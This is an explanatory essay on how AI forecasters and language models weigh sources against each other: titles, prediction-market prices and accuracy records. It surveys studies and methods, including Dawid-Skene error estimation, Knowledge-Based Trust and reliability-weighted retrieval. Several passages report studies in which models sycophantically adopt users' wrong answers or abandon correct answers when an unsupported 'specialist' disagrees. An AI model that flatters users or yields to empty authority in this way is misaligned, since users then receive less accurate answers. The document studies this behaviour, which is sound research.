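Some of the traders who set the prices are now AI systems. Hindustan Times reported in September that FutureSearch, another forecasting company, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio that followed its AI's forecasts. One of Preseen's founders used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in the exchange's history, so luck probably played a part. His co-founder expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

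AI forecasters rely on market prices. The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on Fed decisions since November 2024, and the system did about as well as the market. According to Good Judgment, the system wrote in explaining its April 2026 forecast that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. On ForecastBench, forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

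When models both use and set market prices, agreement between a model and a market is weak evidence, like agreement among experts who copy one another. A false rumour could raise a price, lead several models to raise their forecasts, and then look confirmed when the models' owners bet on those forecasts.

The chance to profit provides some protection, because anyone who checks the rumour can bet against the models. Preseen's winnings suggest that careful research is profitable. But the correction depends on enough traders looking beyond the price, and it will be slow where there is little money to win. A developer can measure how much a model adds by having it forecast before showing it the market price.

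### A market's brand as a credential

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wants the company to be the most authoritative source of real-time probabilities, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025). CNN agreed in December 2025 to use Kalshi's data on air and online, and not to use data from any other prediction market. Mansour had earlier told Axios that Kalshi provided the world's highest-quality data on future events.

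Such deals can turn an exchange's name into a credential. A viewer who sees Kalshi on CNN, or a ChatGPT user who sees "Source: Kalshi" under a percentage, learns who supplied the figure but not how accurate similar figures have been. The deal also determines which exchange's price people see, even when rivals' prices differ. In August 2026 the New York City Council began investigating Kalshi, Polymarket and two other companies over allegations of deceptive marketing, according to CBS News' *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets*.

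Unlike most credentials, this one comes with public data that an assistant can check. Kalshi's accuracy varies so much between subjects that its overall reputation is little help in judging a contract on which words a candidate will use. An assistant can also use the data to compare Kalshi with outsiders. If the hobbyist's Brier score over forty Fed meetings is better than that of Kalshi's prices at the same moments, the assistant has a reason to consult the hobbyist as well, despite the hobbyist's lack of a deal with CNN.

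## What language models do with titles and with accuracy records

An assistant may have good reason to consult the hobbyist and still not do it. Suppose a search puts two pages in its prompt, one with the hobbyist's forecast and forty scored predictions, the other with the forecast of the bank's chief economist. To learn how models respond to such details, researchers keep a claim the same and change who makes it, or how often the source has been right. Many have tested small open models, which take little compute to run thousands of times. The larger commercial models that most people use often behave differently, so a result from one group may not hold for the other.

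### Institutions and famous names

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, which are small or medium-sized by current standards. They gave each model pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and companies. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a person's date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the model's probabilities changed.

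Across 7,440 of these conflicts, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. But an academic title before a person's name made little difference.

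Preferring the government may be reasonable, since one of the invented agencies was a civil registry, which is where most people would look up a date of birth. The test can't show whether the preference makes answers more accurate, because neither version of an invented fact is true. The effect of repetition is harder to defend, because repeating a claim adds no evidence for it. Schuster and colleagues could reverse a model's preference by repeating the less credible source's claim. They also trained models to resist repetition, which reduced its effect by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources.

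*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used the names of real publishers, journals and shops. The researchers showed twelve mostly small models two versions of the same news story, attributed to different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Several models, especially the larger ones, strongly preferred certain outlets, whereas a model that judged only the text would have picked each outlet about half the time. Models with strong preferences tended to agree about which outlets were best. Telling the models to disregard the source had little effect.

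Khan and colleagues also tested models on real articles from a news aggregator, where the texts differed, and the outlet's name still explained most of the choices. This suggests that the models don't use the name only to break ties between texts that say the same thing, which would be fairly harmless.

The models' preferences depended on the subject. They chose a paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if it was about medicine, but only 19% of the time if it was about computer vision. So they took some account of the limits of a journal's expertise, which would have helped in judging Linus Pauling's claims about vitamin C. They were worse at recognising a source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given its name, but in only 53% when given its handle on X.

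In another test, Khan and colleagues replaced the names with statistics about each source. Models differed on whether more followers counted for or against a source, but they consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers. Dougherty and Horne found that a similar measure, the impact factor, did not help predict which studies would replicate. The statistic that models favoured most consistently may therefore be a poor guide to whether a paper is right.

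Popularity also seems to influence models slightly more than reliability does. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of models' updates correlated very weakly with both a source's popularity (0.07) and its rated reliability (0.03). Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

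Part of the trouble was that the models lacked good information about which sources were reliable. Their own reliability scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the ratings the researchers used as a standard. The models' updates followed their own scores (0.46) much more closely than those ratings (0.09). This is mildly encouraging for advocates of track records, because it suggests that a model with better information about its sources might use that information.

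### Expert labels and the break-even rule

Other researchers have attached a claim of expertise to a single answer. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) found that a misleading endorsement does more damage when the endorser claims more expertise, and Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) found that models defer more readily to an answer attributed to a human expert. These results show how often models follow a label, but following an expert can make a model's answers better or worse.

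Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give a simple rule for telling which has happened. Suppose a model answers a set of yes-or-no questions and gets a share a of them right. It then hears an objection to its answers and reconsiders. If it abandons its right answers at rate h and its wrong answers at rate b, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)b − ah.

Reconsidering therefore helps only if

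b/h > a/(1 − a).

To improve by changing its answers, a model that starts at 75% accuracy has to be more than three times as likely to drop a wrong answer as a right one. That rises to more than nine times at 90% and more than 99 times at 99%, because a more accurate model has more right answers to lose.

Tang and Lin tested how models respond to a claimed specialist, using 1,989 questions about medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt that settled the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant disagreed, and in some versions that this assistant specialised in the subject. All five models in the main test lost accuracy when the "specialist" disagreed, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. Two were small open models and three were fairly old commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini.

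In a version where the specialist also gave a short argument, GPT-4o mini started with 91.8% of its answers right. It corrected 70% of its mistakes but abandoned 27.7% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell by almost 20 points. To break even, its correction rate needed to be more than 11 times its abandonment rate, but it was only about 2.5 times as high.

The specialist in these tests disagreed every time, so the disagreement carried no information about who was right. Real experts are more useful, because one who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, will contradict 80% of the model's wrong answers and only 20% of its right ones. Always switching to that expert's answer would give the model a ratio of four. It would raise the accuracy of any model that is right less than 80% of the time and lower the accuracy of any that is right more often. So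 the experiment measures how easily an empty claim of expertise can change a model's answers, and doesn't show that models should ignore experts.

Much of the damage came from the disagreement rather than the label. To isolate the label's effect, Tang and Lin attributed the same two-sentence argument to an anonymous assistant and to a specialist. The specialist label made GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reverse their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often. For four newer commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3). In the tests without arguments, Opus 4.8 hardly ever reversed an answer and was the only model to clear its break-even ratio.

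Tang and Lin also changed what the prompt said about the expert's reliability. The table shows how often each model reversed its answer.

| Model | Expert | Expert who "may be wrong" | Expert with a good track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.6% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.8% | 1.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.4% | 2.2% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 4.4% | 9.0% |

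Mentioning a track record made all five models follow the expert more, although the increase was statistically significant for only two. For three models, warning that the expert might be wrong had a larger effect than mentioning the track record. Any expert might be wrong, but a model could reasonably take the warning as a hint that this one was worse than most.

Recent commercial models also discount claims from unnamed sources. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a new piece of information about an everyday scene, introducing it either as something they had learned or with the words "someone said that". The information moved their probabilities by an average of 16 to 29 points in the expected direction. In 13 of 15 set-ups, including those with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it moved them 2 to 9 points less when presented as hearsay. The dataset records only which way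 each piece of information should move a probability, so the right size for the discount is unknown.

### Swapping two sources' records

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models use track records. In its invented scenarios, two sources disagree about something like where a parcel is. One source was right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it would accept. They then swapped the two records and asked again. If a model relied entirely on the records, the swap would change how often it accepted a given report by 100 percentage points.

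| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

The 27-billion-parameter Qwen models almost always identified which source had been right more often, but this had practically no effect on what they accepted. The larger models relied on the records more, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 still relied on them much less than GPT-6 Sol did. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will use a record just because it interprets the record correctly.

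Zhang and colleagues don't treat either report as the correct choice, but the log-odds weight suggests which one a model should accept if nothing else favours either side. If every level of accuracy seemed equally likely before this short record of eight reports, the better source's estimated accuracy would be (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 80%, and the other's would be 50%. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, so the better source's report has an 80% chance of being true, and a model should accept it every time.

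GPT-6 Sol did perfectly by that standard. But a model that was 51% sure which source was better would make the same choices as one that was 99% sure, so the test doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol would have given a user the figure of 80%.

Models that neglected the accuracy records responded to other features of the reports. Changing the order in which the reports appeared moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, about sixty times as much as swapping the records did. Whether reports came from separate observations or from the same one had a 70-point effect on GPT-5.4. That distinction matters when sources may be copying one another, so GPT-5.4 did one part of judging sources well even though it neglected the records.

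### How the record appears in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues got some models to use the records by changing the prompt. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the main facts of the case, including both records, raised the effect of a swap from 1 point to 26. Arranging the same facts by source barely changed it. Adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised it to 64 points. A similar model, Qwen3.6-27B, ended at 65, but the smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point with every prompt. Nobody has tried these changes on the commercial models in the study.

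Whether a record appears as a list or as a total can also matter. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this with coin tosses instead of sources. After a model has seen 64 tosses of a coin, its estimate of the chance of heads should have the same weight as 64 new tosses. In nine open models, the estimate had the weight of only 20 to 53 tosses when the model had seen a list of outcomes, and 9 to 151 when it had seen only the number of heads and tails. Models with up to 397 billion parameters did no better than ones with 8 billion.

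The problem largely disappeared when a model wrote down the counts in its reasoning before answering. The 64 tosses then had a weight of 58 to 67, whatever form they came in. If the same is true of track records, an assistant that sees the hobbyist's forty forecasts should count the hits and misses before deciding how much they matter.

All of these experiments give the model a record it cannot check, and models can trust numbers far too easily. The six models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) readily criticised a dubious claim when they reviewed it alone. But when they chose among four competing sources, they picked a source with impossible statistics as the most credible 76% to 100% of the time. When the same source gave only minimal detail, they picked it 7% to 36% of the time. A website that invented an excellent forecasting record might well mislead them in the same way, so an assistant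 needs records from somewhere other than the source's own page.

### How far a stated accuracy moves a model

A source's accuracy record should affect a model's confidence as well as its choice of answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured this in two very small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B. They asked each model every multiple-choice question hundreds of times, with and without a hint, and counted how often it picked the option named in the hint.

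In one test, the hint came from a predictor that was right with probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. If the option it names is correct, it had a probability r of naming it. If another option is correct, the probability was (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the hint should therefore multiply the odds of the named option by 3r/(1 − r), which changes its log-odds by

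log(3r/(1 − r)).

This is the earlier log-odds weight for sources, adapted to questions with four options. It is zero when r is 25%, because a predictor that performs at chance provides no information. Below 25% it is negative, so the model should move away from the hint.

The table shows how often a model would pick an option with a hint, assuming it picked that option 50% of the time without the hint and the hint had its average effect.

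| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 82% | 93% |
| 25% | 50% | 83% | 94% |
| 50% | 75% | 83% | 95% |
| 75% | 90% | 84% | 96% |
| 95% | 98% | 87% | 98% |

Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds. It added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the answers of a predictor described as never right. They could move away from an option when a professor said it was wrong, so they seem to have reacted to which option the hint named and mostly ignored the percentage.

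Titles had some effect on these models, since a professor's hint moved them more than a friend's. But a friend's hint moved them about as much as one from the user's dog, which raised the suggested option's probability from 50% to at least about 88%. Even a hint from someone the prompt described as a malicious actor moved them slightly in the suggested direction.

Larger models at least follow a source more often when its accuracy record is better. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions they normally answered correctly, with an added sentence in which a source endorsed a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 50%, and least often when it was 20%.

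Following the source was always a mistake on these questions, but the models couldn't know that, and an answer from an apparently accurate source is a reason to reconsider. Even the 20% source could provide weak evidence, because the questions had up to ten options. If it picked at random among the nine wrong options whenever it erred, its answer should multiply the odds of that option being correct by 9 × 0.2/0.8, or 2.25. A source with 90% accuracy would multiply them by 81. Shapira and colleagues didn't compare the models with a benchmark like this, so it is still unknown whether the models moved far enough or too far.

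### Resisting users and resisting good sources

Developers try to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong. Shapira and colleagues found that these efforts can also make models less likely to learn from good sources. They gave models suggested answers that differed from the models' own, and attributed each to either the user or a trustworthy source such as a textbook. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the suggestions attributed to the user and 98% of those attributed to a trustworthy source, while Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% and 27%.

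Sonnet 5 is too easy to persuade, while Opus 5 barely distinguishes a textbook from a user's guess. Prompts that warned the models against sycophancy also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources, even though the prompts mentioned only users.

The researchers found a likely reason in two small open models. In each model, they set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to agreeing with users. The models then agreed with users less, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts and reference works. Their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The researchers also searched separately for the weights that made the models defer to reliable sources, and about a third of the 1,000 they found were also in the first set.

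Training an assistant out of excessive deference to credentials could also make it ignore a forecaster with an excellent record. A developer would have to test how it responds to both credentials and accuracy records, ideally using the break-even rule, because a model that never changes its mind will look independent while keeping all its mistakes.

### Stated trust and actual bets

A model's stated trust in a source is a poor guide to whether it will follow that source. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models in mid-2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks, from diagnosing disease to recommending music. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a scale from 1 to 100.

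The researchers then showed the models ten predictions from a human expert, such as a cardiologist, and ten from an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. Most of them now favoured the algorithm, often even when its record was much worse. When the human had the better record, the smaller models bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time and the larger ones about 26%.

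Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These were much better at betting on whichever predictor had the better record, and only a slight preference for the algorithm remained. The average gap between the models' stated trust in the algorithm and in the human was now close to zero, but they rated the algorithm higher more often than they did the human.

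Both results had changed within about 18 months, so conclusions about the models of 2024 may no longer apply. But other experiments have also found a gap between models' stated preferences and their choices. Khan and colleagues found that the outlets a model ranked highest when asked directly were often not the ones it favoured when choosing between stories. Schuster and colleagues found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, models named one kind of source as more credible but then favoured the other when the two disagreed about a fact.

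### An experiment that would test a title against a record

None of these studies sets a title directly against a record. The sources in Zhang and colleagues' study had records but no titles, and those in Schuster and colleagues' study had only titles. Tang and Lin gave the track record to the expert, so it supported the title instead of competing with it. Bo and colleagues came closest, since the cardiologist sometimes had the worse record, but the rival was an algorithm, so a model's bets could reflect a bias for or against algorithms.

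A better test would use two people, such as the bank's chief economist and the hobbyist, who give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question. Researchers would combine each title with a good record, a poor record and no record, and vary how many past questions each record covers. They would also swap the order of the two people and give both equally good arguments. Because models' stated trust can differ from their choices, the test should look like an ordinary request with web pages attached. It should include both small models and the strongest commercial ones.

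The right answer would depend on the length of the records. Suppose that economists are typically right on 70% of such questions and hobbyists on 60%, and that this background knowledge is worth as much as 20 scored questions. Adding each person's own record gives these estimates:

| Questions scored | Hobbyist's record | Economist's record | Hobbyist's estimated accuracy | Economist's estimated accuracy |
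|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60% | 70% |
| 8 | 6 right | 5 right | 64% | 68% |
| 40 | 30 right | 25 right | 70% | 65% |

The model should still side with the economist when the record covers eight questions, even though the hobbyist has done better so far. It should side with the hobbyist when the record covers forty. A model that always followed the title or always followed the better record would fail the test.

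The researchers should also ask the model for a probability. Even after forty questions, the hobbyist has only about a 56% chance of being right when the two sources disagree, assuming they make errors independently and both answers seemed equally likely at first. A model that picked the hobbyist and said it was 90% sure would mislead the user about how reliable the answer is, even though it chose the right source.

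## Ways to build accuracy-based weighting into an AI system

Before an AI assistant can weigh a hobbyist's record against an economist's title, someone has to collect the record, estimate accuracy from it and get the model to use that estimate. Statisticians were estimating people's accuracy decades before chatbots existed, sometimes without knowing any of the right answers.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

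Doctors who assess the same patient often record different things. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates even if nobody ever learns the patient's true condition.

This sounds impossible, but with three sources it takes only a little algebra. Suppose A, B and C answer many yes-or-no questions, make their errors independently and are each right more than half the time. If A is right with probability a and B with probability b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Doubling that and subtracting one gives (2a − 1)(2b − 1). Call this number the pair's surplus agreement. The three pairs give three equations, and solving them for A gives

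(2a − 1)² = (surplus of A and B) × (surplus of A and C) / (surplus of B and C).

Suppose sources A and B agree on 66% of the questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives surpluses of 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, where a is A's accuracy, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for B and 60% for C, without looking up any answers.

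Dawid and Skene's method works with any number of raters and categories. It starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates as if that guess were correct. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) explains that each rater gets a table of error rates instead of one overall score. *Package {rater}*, the manual for their software, includes a data set in which five anaesthetists rated 45 patients' health before surgery on a four-point scale. An anaesthetist's table can show a tendency to rate the sickest patients as slightly healthier than they are.

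The method is still in use. *BayesPath* (2026) describes an AI system for reading pathology slides that uses a version of it to estimate the errors of its own image-reading component. The system found the main errors, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle, without being given any correct labels.

The formula's weak point is that it assumes errors are independent. *Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation* warns that raters tend to make the same mistakes on hard items, which makes the results overconfident. Copying is a worse problem. Suppose A is still right 90% of the time, but B and C republish the same feed, which is right 70% of the time. A agrees with each of them on 66% of the questions, and they always agree with each other. The formula now gives 100% for B and C and 66% for A, so an assistant using it would trust the copiers completely and the best source least.

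### Scoring websites by their facts

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google tried to score websites by the correctness of their facts instead of by their links. Google's software had extracted 2.8 billion statements from more than two billion pages. Each statement had a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

A wrong statement could be the website's mistake or the software's. In the paper's example, five extraction programs read eight pages and report Obama's nationality as American 12 times and Kenyan 12 times. But four of the pages say American and only two say Kenyan, and most of the other Kenyan readings come from two bad programs. The procedure therefore estimates the quality of the programs as well as the websites:

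1. Assume that every website is 80% accurate, and give the programs typical error rates.
2. Estimate whether each page really contains each statement that the programs extracted from it.
3. Estimate the probability that each statement is true, giving more weight to accurate websites.
4. Set each website's accuracy to the average probability of its statements.
5. Update the programs' error rates and go back to step 2, until the numbers settle.

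Dong and colleagues scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites this way. In a random sample of 2,000 websites, the scores were almost uncorrelated with PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of the web by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also manually checked 100 websites with very high accuracy scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A good website with few links therefore has a much better chance of ranking highly under this system than under PageRank.

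Twelve of the 100 websites failed the check because their facts were mostly trivial. A site about Hindi films could score well by repeatedly stating that the films were in Hindi. The format also can't represent most of what people ask an assistant. It can record "Barack Obama, nationality, USA" but not a forecast of interest rates or an argument about a drug's side effects.

Agreement between websites wasn't enough on its own to produce accurate probabilities. The main version of the method had a Brier score of 0.105, while giving every test statement an 11.5% chance, the share that were true, would have scored about 0.10. When Dong and colleagues used Freebase, an edited database of facts, to set the websites' starting accuracy, the score improved to 0.054. That may overstate the improvement, because more than half of the test answers also came from Freebase. The method was meant to replace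 reputation, but it still worked best when it started from a source people already trusted.

### What copying does to the estimates

Dong and colleagues did not solve the problem of copying between websites because the available methods could not handle billions of sources. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues had measured the harm from copying on a smaller scale, using 2011 data from 38 websites with flight times and gates and 55 with stock data. They treated the airlines' own websites as correct for flights and a vote among five popular financial sites as correct for stocks. The table shows how often several methods picked the right value on one day.

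| Method | Flights | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 86.4% | 90.8% |
| Plain vote without the known copiers | 92.7% | 92.3% |
| TruthFinder, which weights by estimated trust | 79.3% | 91.1% |
| 3-Estimates, which also weights by estimated trust | 70.8% | 90.5% |
| AccuCopy, which also looks for copying | 94.3% | 89.2% |
| AccuCopy, given the sources' measured accuracy and the known copiers | 96.0% | 95.8% |

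For flight data, most methods that estimated how far to trust each website without checking whether websites copied one another did worse than a plain vote. One group of four websites gave identical flight data that was right only 53% of the time. Because the websites in such groups agreed, the methods rated them highly and rated websites that disagreed with them lower.

AccuCopy detects copying between sources by looking for shared mistakes. Two websites that give the same wrong departure time probably share a feed, whereas two that give the right time may each have looked it up. The method worked well for flights but backfired for stocks, because it counted nearly correct figures as shared mistakes and so found copying where there probably was none.

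When Li and colleagues supplied each website's measured accuracy, every method beat the plain vote on flight data. So weighting by accuracy worked, and the problem was inferring accuracy from agreement among websites. A developer would probably gain more from checking a few hundred claims from each important source than from finding a cleverer way to count votes.

Even a checked accuracy score can be misleading. Bloomberg was right on only 83% of the stock data, compared with 94% for Google Finance, possibly because Bloomberg defined some figures differently, such as the price-to-earnings ratio. If so, an assistant that relied on the score alone would trust Bloomberg too little.

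### Retrieval that weights its sources

Ordinary retrieval picks the documents that best match the question, whoever wrote them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RA-RAG that also estimates how reliable each source is. Before anyone uses the system, a language model answers a set of factual questions using one source's documents at a time. The system takes a vote on each question, scores each source by how often its answer won, and repeats the vote with weights based on those scores.

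If a source's estimated accuracy is w and there are N sources, its weight is Nw − 1. With nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that is right 10% of the time gets −0.1. When a user asks a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable, stops once it has found four with relevant information, and takes a weighted vote among them.

Hwang and colleagues tested this with nine artificial sources. The good ones were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 10%. The table shows how often a small Llama 3 model then gave the right answer.

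| Bad sources out of nine | RA-RAG | Unweighted vote | Ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.7% | 74.0% | 61.2% |
| 4 | 69.6% | 63.4% | 45.8% |
| 7 | 55.8% | 32.7% | 29.4% |

Weighting made no difference when nearly all the sources were good, but with seven bad ones it raised accuracy by 23 points over the unweighted vote. In that case, it did as well as a version that was given every source's true accuracy.

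Voting could identify the two good sources among seven bad ones because each bad source picked its wrong answers at random from nine possibilities, so the bad sources seldom agreed. Seven websites that repeated the same propaganda would agree nearly all the time, and RA-RAG would probably rate them as the reliable ones.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the first stage on three real sources: two politicians and a breaking-news account on X. They used Google News and GPT-4o mini to judge each source's claims, and compared the results with fact-checkers' verdicts.

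| Source | Claims | RA-RAG's estimate | Share true according to fact-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| X account | 244 | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates are fairly close, but Google News may have returned the fact-checkers' own articles, in which case the system was partly copying the answers. The politicians' claims also came from PolitiFact, which picks claims that seem to need checking, so Politician A's 16.5% doesn't mean that five in six of the politician's statements are false. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised subjects, where there are few other sources to compare. The method also reacts slowly if a reliable account suddenly starts publishing falsehoods, for example after a hack.

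*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) instead describes a system that updates each source's reliability score from users' feedback on the answers. The system scores usefulness separately, because models sometimes ignore the documents they receive, and a source shouldn't get credit for an answer it didn't influence. Feedback works if users soon find out whether the answer was right, as with a question about a shop's opening hours, but a woman who asks about acetaminophen in pregnancy can report only whether the answer sounded right.

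*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplied each document's score for matching the question by a fixed number for its type of source. On a set of 120 health documents, this raised the share of the top five results that were relevant from 48% to 72%. The numbers depend on standing and don't change when a source makes mistakes, so the CDC's weight would have stayed the same after the change to its page on vaccines and autism.

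### Starting from a credential and revising it

A fixed number for each type of source is a reasonable place to start if the source's record can then change it. Let p be the accuracy an assistant expects from a source because of its credentials, and let N be the number of scored claims that this expectation is worth. If the source then gets k of n claims right, the new estimate is

(Np + k)/(N + n).

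The earlier test comparing an economist's title with a hobbyist's record used this arithmetic. Pullin and colleagues use the same form in their software, where each rater starts at 60%, and that starting value counts as much as eight observations.

Take a government agency that starts at 70% and a blogger who starts at 50%, with both expectations worth 20 observations.

| Source | Starting estimate | Record | Calculation | New estimate |
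|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 70% | 22 of 40 right | (14 + 22)/60 | 60% |
| Blogger | 50% | 34 of 40 right | (10 + 34)/60 | 73% |
| Blogger, early on | 50% | 4 of 5 right | (10 + 4)/25 | 56% |

After five claims, the blogger has been right 80% of the time but still rates well below the agency's starting figure. After forty, the blogger is clearly ahead, at 0.73 to the agency's 0.6. Suppose the two then disagree on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds in the blogger's favour are (0.73/0.27)/(0.6/0.4), or about 1.8 to one, which gives the blogger's answer roughly a 65% chance of being right.

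Much of the dispute between credentials and track records is about how large N should be. With these records, the agency and the blogger tie at 64% when N is 60, and the agency leads at any higher N. Both sides can therefore accept the formula, with supporters of credentials arguing for a larger N than supporters of track records.

N can be calculated from how much the members of a group differ in accuracy. In the standard model behind the formula, the variance of accuracy within a group is p(1 − p)/(N + 1). If agencies average 70% and the standard deviation between them is 10 points, N is 20. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, N is 83, because once you know that a source is an agency, you know nearly everything about its accuracy. Bloggers probably vary a lot more. A standard deviation of 20 points around an average of 50% gives an N of about 5, so a blogger who was right 4 times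 out of 5 would be rated about 65% accurate.

A developer could estimate both numbers by scoring a random sample from each group. Pullin and colleagues describe a version of Dawid and Skene's model that similarly uses all the raters' results to inform the estimate for each rater. Without such data, the developer would have to guess, and should publish the guesses so that an agency or a blogger can challenge them. Someone also has to decide which group a source belongs to. A retired government statistician who writes a blog could start at 50% or 70%, depending on who assigns the group.

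Old results should count for less if a source has changed. Suppose an agency got 180 of 200 claims right, then changed leaders and got 5 of the next 20 right. If the system started with an accuracy estimate of 70%, weighted as 20 observations, the plain formula would still put the agency's accuracy at 83%. Counting each old claim as a tenth of a claim would lower the estimate to 62%.

The same formula can give a separate estimate for each subject. The blogger's overall 73% can be the starting point for every subject, again counted as 20 observations. If the blogger has then got only 3 of 8 claims about employment right, the estimate for employment is (14.7 + 3)/28, or 63%, and the estimates for other subjects don't change. Strictly, the developer should leave those eight claims out of the starting figure. Finer divisions don't always help. Li and colleagues found that separate trust scores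 for each kind of data, such as share prices and dividends, raised one method's accuracy on stocks from 91.3% to 92.9% but lowered it on flights from 84.4% to 83.3%.

### Public scorekeeping

Weighting sources by accuracy requires scored claims, and most public figures have never entered a forecasting tournament. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, proposes scoring them anyway. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a browser tool that would show how reliable a person or organisation has been on a given topic, with a warning for those with bad records.

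The tool would first collect a source's past public statements. It would then sample specific claims, record their dates and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would check the facts against primary sources, the predictions against events, and the promises against what the source later did. The tool would combine the results into a rating for each type of claim, and users could see how it scored each claim.

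Many claims would be vague, and Forethought's best guess is to average the score over the plausible readings. Suppose a columnist wrote that inflation "could well" pass 4%, and half of readers took that to mean a 40% chance and half a 70% chance. If inflation did pass 4%, the columnist's Brier score would be the average of 0.36 and 0.09, or about 0.23. For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust as the judge, but users could then choose a judge that already agrees with them.

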